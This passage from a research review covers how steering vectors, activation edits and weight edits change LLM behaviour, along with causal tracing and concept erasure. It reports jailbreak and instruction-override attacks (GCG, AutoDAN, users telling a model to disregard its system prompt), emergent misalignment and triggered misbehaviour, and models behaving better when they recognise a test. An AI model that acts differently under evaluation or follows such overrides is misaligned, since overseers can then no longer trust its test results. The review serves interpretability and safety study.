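Here |y| is the number of tokens in y, so the lengths of the answers do not decide the result. The weight β is the log-probability of y minus that of y_c in the unedited model, with a minimum of 1. If these are −40 for y and −100 for y_c, β is 60. An answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is very improbable, so it gets a large weight. The other half of the objective trains the same vector to suppress the concept, by removing the vector's direction from the activations and making the ordinary answer more probable.

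The table gives AxBench steering scores. For the smaller models, the scores are from the earlier of the two layers. The two larger models wrote longer answers on a smaller set of 100 concepts, so their scores are not comparable with the others.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 1.08 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.30 | 0.32 | – | – |
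| Vector trained to predict the wanted answers | 0.66 | 0.79 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.76 | 0.89 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA trained with RePS | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

In Gemma-2-9B, ordinary training raised the score of a fixed vector from 0.32 to 0.79. RePS added another 0.10 there, but almost nothing in the two larger models. Training alone does not ensure that a vector steers well, since AxBench had included one trained on the wanted answers, and it scored 0.026, the lowest of all methods. Wu, Yu and colleagues varied the vector's strength at random during training, which they say made training much more stable. They also found that the more flexible edits, LoRA and LoReFT, scored lower than the single vector in the larger models, though a longer search for good settings might change that.

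The same vectors can keep a concept out of an answer. When a user asked for a concept that the operator wanted to prevent, a system prompt forbidding it scored 1.26 in Gemma-3-27B and the RePS vector scored 1.03. The vector did better when users told the model to disregard its instructions. Users cannot switch the vector off this way, because the program adds it in every run. In a test with 20 rules similar to ones a developer might put in a system prompt, the best prompt scored 0.43 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.28 in Gemma-3-27B, compared with 0.87 and 0.73 for the vector.

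Prompts failed more often in the larger models, which were better at following the attacker's instructions as well as the developer's. The vector's advantage also depended on the layer, and at the worse of the two layers in Gemma-2-9B it did no better than the prompt. Against another attack, which filled the context with examples of the rule being broken, the vector only matched a system prompt placed after the user's message, although a prompt placed there can leak into the answer. Developers have since trained models to rank instructions by source, which should reduce the vector's advantage, but nobody has repeated the comparison on a model with that training.

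### Safety, truthfulness and bias

Developers more often want to change how a model behaves than what it talks about. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that act on the input, activations or output logits without gradient training. The study left out direct edits to weights, so it does not show how they compare with activation edits.

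The table gives results for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the four models. The first two methods are written prompts, and the next three change activations. DoLa and ROSE adjust the logits. DoLa contrasts the predictions of later layers with those of earlier ones. ROSE runs the model again with a prompt meant to produce bad answers, then subtracts a fraction of the resulting logits from the original ones.

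| Method | Harmful requests refused | Truthful answers | Correct answers on bias test | Chat quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 8.95 |
| Llama 2's default system prompt | 97.5% | 43.3% | 92.4% | 8.94 |
| Prompt that ranks safety above helpfulness | 100% | 42.4% | 65.5% | 9.30 |
| Vector for refusal | 84.0% | 37.8% | 93.7% | 8.63 |
| Vector against sycophancy | 97.5% | 44.3% | 94.6% | 6.40 |
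| Projection for truthfulness | 0.0% | 40.9% | 95.1% | 1.00 |
| DoLa | 92.5% | 38.2% | 94.2% | 8.80 |
| ROSE | 70.0% | 53.1% | 86.7% | 8.29 |

The vector for refusal made the model refuse less, while the vector against sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) made it refuse more and write worse. The truthfulness projection made the model write nonsense, which got a refusal rate of zero only because the scoring looks for typical refusal phrases. The researchers took most settings from earlier papers instead of tuning them for each model, which probably hurt the activation methods most. AxBench did tune its settings, so it measures how well steering can work, while this study measures what an operator might get by following published instructions.

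Si and colleagues' results only partly support their recommendation of activation methods for improving truthfulness and reducing bias. In all four models, ROSE had the highest score for picking the true answer. An activation method gave the best bias score in three models, but each gain was under three percentage points. In Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, the same method also badly damaged chat quality. None of the eight combinations of methods tested on Llama-2-7B improved safety, truthfulness and bias together.

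Prompts worked well against some attacks here, which seems to conflict with the results for RePS. In Llama-3.1-8B, the GCG attack, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request, succeeded 58% of the time without a defence. The default system prompt cut this to 5.5%, while the refusal vector cut it only to 49.5%. But the researchers generated the attack strings in advance and measured how well they transferred, so even a small change to the input could make them fail. Against AutoDAN, which generates attacks in ordinary language, the same system prompt only cut the success rate from 71% to 52.5%. The users in the RePS tests also wrote in ordinary language, and they addressed the system prompt directly.

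### What steering costs

Researchers often recommend steering vectors as a low-computation alternative to prompts. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025), an essay by AxBench's lead author, estimates how much computation each method adds per generated token in a model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows these estimates.

| Method | Context of 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
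| Prompt of 50 tokens | 0.20% | 0.03% | 0.008% |
| Prompt of 400 tokens | 1.56% | 0.24% | 0.06% |
| Steering vector | 0.00019% | 0.00019% | 0.00018% |
| Rank-8 LoRA in one layer, kept separate | 0.003% | 0.003% | 0.0029% |
| ReFT, applied to the prompt only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 4,096 tokens, the vector uses less than a thousandth of the compute that the long prompt does, but this saves only a quarter of one per cent of the total. These estimates are rough. For the same case, the essay's closing discussion puts the long prompt's compute at under 0.06%, while its formula gives about 0.11%. Wu concludes that efficiency is a weak argument for steering, since vectors also take work to train, store and build into the software.

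On Llama-2-7B, Si and colleagues measured 8.6 seconds per answer without any edit and 10.8 seconds with the refusal vector. Nearly all of the extra time came from longer answers, since generating each token took about 27 milliseconds in both cases. ROSE took 19.3 seconds per answer because it runs the model twice. A prompt of several hundred tokens slightly reduced the time per answer because it made the answers shorter.

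### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait such as sycophancy. These traits show up in many kinds of conversation, and an operator may want to track them even when nobody has asked for them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can build a persona vector automatically from a written description of the trait.

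To compute a persona vector, the software first needs pairs of contrasting prompts. *Steering at the Source* (2026) gives an example for the trait "evil", in which one system prompt tells the model to show malice and aim to cause suffering, and the other asks for ethical, helpful answers. The model answers the same questions under both. In the version that *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes, the software computes a difference-of-means vector from the answers for each of five prompt pairs, then averages the five vectors to get the persona vector. For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers used layer 20 of 28.

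An operator can use the vector to monitor or weaken the trait during a run. In preventative steering, the operator instead adds the vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning the model, then removes it afterwards. Suppose again that the second coordinate of an activation tracks a trait, that the model starts at (2, 1), and that some flawed training data would push it to (2, 4). If the software adds (0, 3) during training, the activation is already at (2, 4), so training creates no pressure to change the weights in that direction. When the vector is removed, the activation returns to (2, 1). In practice, one vector will rarely capture all of the data's effects on a trait, so some of them may still reach the weights.

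A prompt or a weight change can play the same part in training as a vector. Inoculation prompting adds a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait during training and removes the prompt afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) gives a similar explanation, that the prompt narrows the gap between what the model already does and the behaviour in the training data. Earlier work cited in *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that only prompts with a suitable meaning had this effect, and that prompts that bring out the trait more strongly protect better. *Inoculation Adapters* puts the trait into a small set of extra weights instead.

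All three could have side effects that a measure of the trait would miss. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) sets out a test for these, using vectors for sycophancy and hallucination at 13 strengths from 0 to 3. At each strength, the test checks whether the fine-tuned model complies with harmful requests and keeps its general knowledge. For run-time steering, it measures only the trait and the coherence of the text, so the design cannot show whether preventative or run-time steering is safer.

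### Emergent misalignment

Interest in steering during training grew after researchers found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour broadly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises the original experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned a model on code with security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, in 20% of samples for eight selected questions and 6% for a set of 48 fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when the training examples presented nearly the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

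The effect, called emergent misalignment, can arise without a large change to the weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that it appears across model families and sizes, even when training is limited to a rank-one update. According to the paper, the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and a single rate does not distinguish misconduct from general loss of ability. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

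Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage was broad but uneven, and partly predictable. The model's activations while reading a test question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. The fine-tuning also shifted activations in similar directions on training questions and unrelated ones. This resembles the earlier finding that some LoRA updates act almost like a single steering vector, and would explain why fine-tuning on code affects answers on other subjects. The researchers also tried several learning schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well without the broad damage, but found no strong example.

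If fine-tuning adds something like a steering vector, an opposite edit to activations should weaken its effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tested this on Llama-3.3-70B. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then steered it towards honesty with a vector taken from the model before fine-tuning. Moving activations to a fixed target lowered the rate to 24.2%, and reflecting them across the boundary lowered it to 20.8%. On a separate honesty test, fine-tuning had lowered the score from 56.3% to 46.2%, and the two methods raised it to 79.4% and 74.6% respectively. The steered model was more honest than the original but still gave misaligned answers at least a fifth of the time, so dishonesty was only part of what it had learned from fine-tuning.

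*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compares edits to activations and weights more directly, in Qwen2.5-14B. The paper identifies a small set of directions, present before any fine-tuning, that seemed to carry the bad persona. Removing these directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model without the harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing them from the gradient, which determines how the weights change, left the fine-tuned model's rate at 26.6%. Editing the weights after training did not remove the misalignment either.

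The weight edits may have failed because a network can reach the same activations by several routes. Matrices that already write along the persona directions can write more when their inputs change, even if no weight update points along those directions. Glass and colleagues saw something similar when fine-tuning restored refusals without reversing the edit that had removed them. Removing the directions from the activations blocks every route at that point in the network. Adding a trait during training can protect a model because learning the trait then does not lower the loss. Removing the trait during training can also protect it, since any movement towards the trait has no effect on the output and so does not lower the loss either.

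The protection can be incomplete. *Inoculation Prompting* found that its protected models still gave misaligned answers, though very rarely, and suggested that they may have learned to show the trait only when something triggers it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites evidence that harmless prompts resembling the training prompt can bring the misalignment back, even in models that pass the standard tests.

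### Steering in developers' own tests

All these steering results come from open models. AxBench covers models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the reply on SAEs succeeded in only one model. RePS was tested on models with up to 27 billion parameters, and the persona directions come from a single 14-billion-parameter model. Only the trustworthiness comparison and the honesty experiment used models as large as 70 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot edit the activations of the strongest models, so the evidence about them comes from the companies that build them, mainly in the system cards Anthropic publishes with each release.

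Anthropic has used steering to check whether its test results can be trusted. A model may behave well only because it recognises a test, and a prompt insisting that the situation is real could itself make the model suspicious. *Tim Hua's Shortform* recounts that Anthropic had found Claude Sonnet 4.5 increasingly aware of being evaluated and tried removing this recognition from its activations. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero in the ordinary test to 8% when the researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness.

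The new rate is not necessarily the model's true rate outside tests. A vector for "this is a test" could also encode some caution or concern for ethics, and subtracting it would then cause misconduct whatever the model believed about its situation. The result is better evidence that the original 0% was unreliable than that the new rate is accurate. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, a critical newsletter article, reports a similar pattern from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, where suppressing the vectors for evaluation awareness increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts.

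*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes emotion vectors built from the model's activations on stories about characters who feel those emotions. Steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more frequent, and steering towards negative ones made them less frequent. Someone who knew only the vectors' names would probably have expected the opposite, so even a well-labelled vector needs to be tested for its effect on behaviour.

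Steering vectors have also come close to ordinary use in a public product. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to make the model less effective at helping people build highly capable AI. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report, lists the methods as changes to the prompt, steering vectors and fine-tuning of a small number of parameters, all without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how, after strong criticism, Anthropic replaced this approach within 48 hours with a visible switch to an older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the release records the revision. Steering suited the original plan unusually well because strong vectors tend to make answers worse, and this usual drawback was the intended effect.

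## Whether knowing where something is stored shows where to edit

Editing a network's internals requires choosing which components to change, and many researchers expect interpretability, the study of what a network's parts do, to guide that choice. They assume that a fact or trait is located in a limited set of components, that causal tests can find those components, and that editing them works best.

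Meng and colleagues followed this reasoning when they chose the layers for ROME and MEMIT, and both methods worked. But the same edits might have worked just as well at other layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by editing the same facts at many layers. Their results are strong evidence against the premise that an edit works best where the fact is stored.

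### How causal tracing works

The usual test for locating a fact is causal tracing, which damages the input and measures how much of the answer comes back when one activation is repaired by hand. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it has three steps:

1. Run the model normally and record every activation. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
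3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the recorded activation at one token and one layer, and let the later layers compute from it.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy)

If restoring one activation raises the probability to 0.47, the effect is 0.469/0.922, or about 0.51. Repeating the third step for every token and layer shows where the activations carry the answer. In practice, researchers restore several adjacent layers at once. Hase and colleagues restored five and scored each layer by its strongest effect at any token.

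On average, the strongest effects in MLPs are in early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, but individual facts vary a great deal. In GPT-J, Hase and colleagues found that many facts had their strongest effects in the first three layers or around layers 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. The layer also depends on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in".

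### Tracing results and successful edits

Hase and colleagues took 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completed correctly and used ROME to edit each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured an edit's success by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. If the usual reasoning is right, an edit should work better at layers where the fact has a strong tracing effect.

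The tracing effect barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

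A weakness of this test is that ROME hardly ever failed. Its average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variation probably came from that layer, which left little for tracing to explain. Further experiments partly address this weakness. Hase and colleagues also used MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and tried four other goals: suppressing the true answer, strengthening it, restoring the answer the noise had produced, and making the model give the true answer despite the noise. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

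Tracing helped most when fine-tuning had to produce the true answer from a noisy input, which is the situation that tracing creates. Even then, it added only about 3 points. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, ZsRE, rephrased questions, and a different test that sets activations to zero. All these experiments used short factual sentences in English and models with at most 6 billion parameters.

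*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that tracing can still be a better guide to which layers to edit on average than to where to edit each fact. It examines LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success rose and fell together across layers, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where tracing effects had already declined. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a flaw specific to tracing can't explain the difference.

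Editing methods still use tracing in this averaged form. *Moir* (2026), for example, traced several models and chose the seven adjacent layers with the highest total effect in each, such as layers 2 to 8 in Llama-3.1-8B. An operator could instead try the edit at each layer, which measures the result directly.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

One explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the components that carry it. Suppose that layers 16 to 20 add 4 to the score of "Seattle". If an edit at layer 6 leads to an extra 10 for "Paris", the model answers "Paris", even though the later layers still add 4 to "Seattle". This would explain why later attention heads still carried the old answer in the models that Xie and colleagues edited.

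An edit can therefore put a fact into a layer that never held it. Hase and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this directly, that many layers could store a given fact and that it happens to be in only some of them. They find this surprising because reordering a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it should matter where information enters.

Later layers can also compensate for a change, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose one attention head normally adds 3 to the right answer's score. When someone switches it off, a later head that normally adds nothing adds 2, so the score falls by only 1. A test that removes components would understate the first head's role, and an operator who removed that head to erase the fact would leave most of it available. Self-repair is probably a smaller obstacle to writing a new fact, because the operator can make the new signal strong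 enough to outweigh any compensation.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing finds where activations carry a fact during a run, while an editor needs to know where changing the weights would alter the answer. Tracing can therefore correctly locate a fact in one layer even when an edit works in another. This also matters for interpretability research, because many researchers edit a component to confirm that they have found the right one. If edits to other components also work, a successful edit is only weak evidence that they have.

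Tracing did help at a coarser scale by drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. However, tracing also showed large effects in attention layers, and only editing experiments established that MLPs were the better target.

### Editing the layers that look a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the problem is tracing rather than localisation in general. They divide the recall of a fact into two stages. When the model processes an athlete's name, certain MLP layers add information about the person, including their sport, to the residual stream. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Methods that measure only the effect on the output tend to pick the extraction stage. An edit there changes how the model outputs the fact but leaves the fact in the residual stream,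 so another kind of question may still retrieve it.

To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict the athlete's sport from the activations, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so for that dataset they first found the components that acted directly on the final scores, and then the MLPs that had the most influence through those components. They fine-tuned only the chosen parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and kept the number of trainable weights the same for nearly every method of choosing parts.

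In the main experiment, the researchers edited models to change the sport they gave for 16 or 64 athletes. All the training prompts had the form "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of", so the researchers also tested the models with multiple-choice questions. On these questions, models with edited lookup layers gave the new sport more than 40% more often than models edited by any other method. The researchers then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining brought back about 20% of the old knowledge after edits to the lookup layers, and up to 63% after edits to parts chosen by tracing.

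Probe results were similar. In the models edited by tracing, a probe could still recover the old sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy. This evidence is partly circular because the researchers had used probes to choose the lookup layers. The multiple-choice and retraining results don't have that problem.

The advantage was smaller on other tasks. When the researchers edited the model to say that every athlete in one sport played golf, most methods of choosing which parts to edit did about equally well. On CounterFact, editing the lookup layers again did best on multiple-choice questions, but retraining brought back almost none of the original facts, whichever parts had been edited.

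These findings are consistent with Hase and colleagues' conclusion that tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. Editing the parts that tracing selected often worked no better than training the whole model. But Hase and colleagues mainly measured efficacy, and editing almost any layer can change the answer to one prompt. Guo and colleagues measured whether the edit held in a new format and after retraining, and location made a large difference in those tests.

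### Erasing a concept from the weights

Erasing knowledge is a harder test than replacing an answer, because overriding the knowledge isn't enough. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to decide which weights to change. Their method, PISCES, edits the columns of the second MLP matrix, which has one column for each neuron.

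An SAE trained on MLP outputs can split up these columns too, since an MLP's output is a weighted sum of them. The operator looks for features whose vectors strongly raise or lower the scores of words about the concept, and checks the candidates by hand. In each column where such a feature has a high level, the method replaces that level with a negative one:

new level = −μ · (highest level of the feature in any column)

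Suppose a column is 3d₁ + 2d₂, where d₁ stands for Harry Potter and d₂ for schools. If the highest level of d₁ in any column is 4 and the operator sets μ to 0.5, the column becomes −2d₁ + 2d₂. The neuron still promotes words about schools but now suppresses words about Harry Potter. The method leaves most columns unchanged because the SAE reconstructs each one with a small error, and editing them all would accumulate these errors.

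Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, guns and uranium, from two models. They tried 100 settings for each method. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the unedited model's. "Similar topics" are subjects close to the erased concept, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. "After retraining" is accuracy after they fine-tuned the edited model on text about the erased concept that did not contain the test answers. RMU fine-tunes the model to change its activations, and ELM learns a LoRA update.

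| Method | Gemma-2-2B: erased concept | Similar topics | After retraining | Llama-3.1-8B: erased concept | Similar topics | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 79.5 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 102.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

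In Llama, PISCES and RMU were about equally good at erasing the concept and preserving similar ones, but retraining restored most of the knowledge RMU had erased and much less of what PISCES had erased. In Gemma, MEMIT resisted retraining as well as PISCES did, but it also destroyed most of the model's knowledge of similar topics. Erasing a concept is harder for MEMIT and AlphaEdit because they edit one fact at a time and a concept involves many facts.

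The comparison is between whole methods, so it can't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right columns. There is more direct evidence that the choice matters: the model retained less of a concept after the edit when the features matched it closely, as for golf and baseball (a correlation of −0.72 in Gemma). The SAE had no clean feature for uranium, and the method did worse there. Hase and colleagues failed to find such a link between understanding and editing with tracing, but the evidence for it here comes from only 11 concepts.

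Both of these successes concern factual knowledge. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that most editing research focuses on facts because they have a clear target and established tests. It is still an open question whether a trait such as politeness has a location in the same sense.

### Superposition and the choice of unit

Localisation also depends on the unit researchers examine. Guo and colleagues chose whole layers, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose SAE features. Single neurons would be simpler because finding them requires no second network, but many respond to things that seem unrelated. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023).

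The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that involves several neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts, and the network places them 120° apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only A is present, comparing the activations with the three directions gives 1 for A and −0.5 for the others. Setting negative numbers to zero with a non-linear function then leaves only A, so the network makes no mistake. When A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each score only 0.5. The scheme works well as long as few concepts occur together.

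Under superposition, editing one neuron is a poor way to edit one concept. The first neuron in the example helps represent all three concepts, so switching it off affects them all. An operator would first have to recover the concepts' directions, which SAEs are designed to do.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, disputes this account. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In that circuit, an image model seemed to hide a car feature in a combination of dog neurons. The essay calls this a misreading because no later neuron reads that combination. It proposes instead that neurons grow related offshoots during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

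In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These estimates depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job. *David Africa's Shortform* (2026) summarises another finding from Cammarata's essay, that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly found copies of existing neurons. If so, the choice between neurons and SAE features may matter less for editing than it seemed.

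### Describing a neuron and using it

Cammarata's 90% figure is about describing the neuron, but an operator needs to know how changing the neuron affects the output. AxBench showed that a direction can detect a concept well and still be nearly useless for steering.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), partly tests this. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the expert sub-networks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons. From a description alone, a second model could predict a neuron's activations well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from switching that neuron off. The descriptions therefore capture much of what the rest of the network uses, but the experiment tested replacing neurons and did not test steering with them.

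Those results come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token if its loss may rise by 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons. So even if every neuron in a large model has a clear meaning, an operator may have to account for many more of them to explain one answer than in a small model.

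In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to the output rather than what activates it. They checked their answers by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which were related to the fact.

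A neuron whose output has a single clear meaning may still be a bad place to edit. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Weakening this neuron to change the model's answers about the Gospel might also damage its answers about the tool.

In the companion study on control, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream as a steering vector. These vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did, without needing training. This is good evidence that neurons can be used to control broad behaviour. Shone and Dunlap also tested unlearning methods on cybersecurity knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Neurons helped to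 reveal this failure, but that does not show that they can fix it.

### Whether low-level understanding carries upwards

Facts about units as small as single neurons, or even about directions, may explain very little about a model's goals or values. Someone can understand transistors perfectly and know nothing about the program that runs on them, and the same program can run on a quite different chip. Something similar seems to hold for networks, since training will often still produce a network that does roughly the same job if developers replace the non-linear function or force random groups of connections to share weights.

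One reply is that the number of levels of abstraction matters. Perhaps seven levels separate a transistor from a video game, and each took people years to work out, but there may be only one or two between directions in activation space and behaviour. Another reply is that no reliable higher level may exist, so anyone who wants to predict everything a network does has to work with directions and simple functions of them. But people predict animals, companies and markets fairly well without a complete account of their parts. The disagreement is partly about how exact a description needs to be. For safety, a rough description that works in new situations may be more useful than an exact one that nobody can apply to them.

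The comparison with transistors is also limited, because engineers design computers to keep their levels separate and nobody does this for a trained network. Knowing that many different networks could learn the same job is little help to someone who has to edit one of them. For example, no description of Gemma2's knowledge or goals would include the rescaling step that probably made AlphaEdit fail on it.

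Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from explaining models completely from the bottom up. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards monitoring models, investigating the causes of misconduct and studying cognition "at different levels of abstraction". The reasons given are mostly practical: models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and developers need explanations of misconduct now. The shift reflects a judgement about what is urgent and isn't evidence that the older programme can't succeed.

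A treatment for Parkinson's disease supports the idea that people can usefully act on many units at once without understanding each one. Surgeons place an electrode deep in the brain, where it sends out more than a hundred pulses a second. The pulses affect many neurons, and doctors adjust their strength by watching the patient, much as an operator tunes a steering vector. The treatment reduces tremor and stiffness, although researchers still disagree about exactly how.

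But localisation matters in this treatment too. Research on the brain circuits that control movement helped surgeons choose the target, and an electrode a few millimetres away from it can impair speech or cause muscle contractions. Surgeons need to find the right region but don't need to identify the right neurons within it. The treatment also changes something broad and continuous. It can't replace one memory with another, which is closer to what an operator uses ROME to do.
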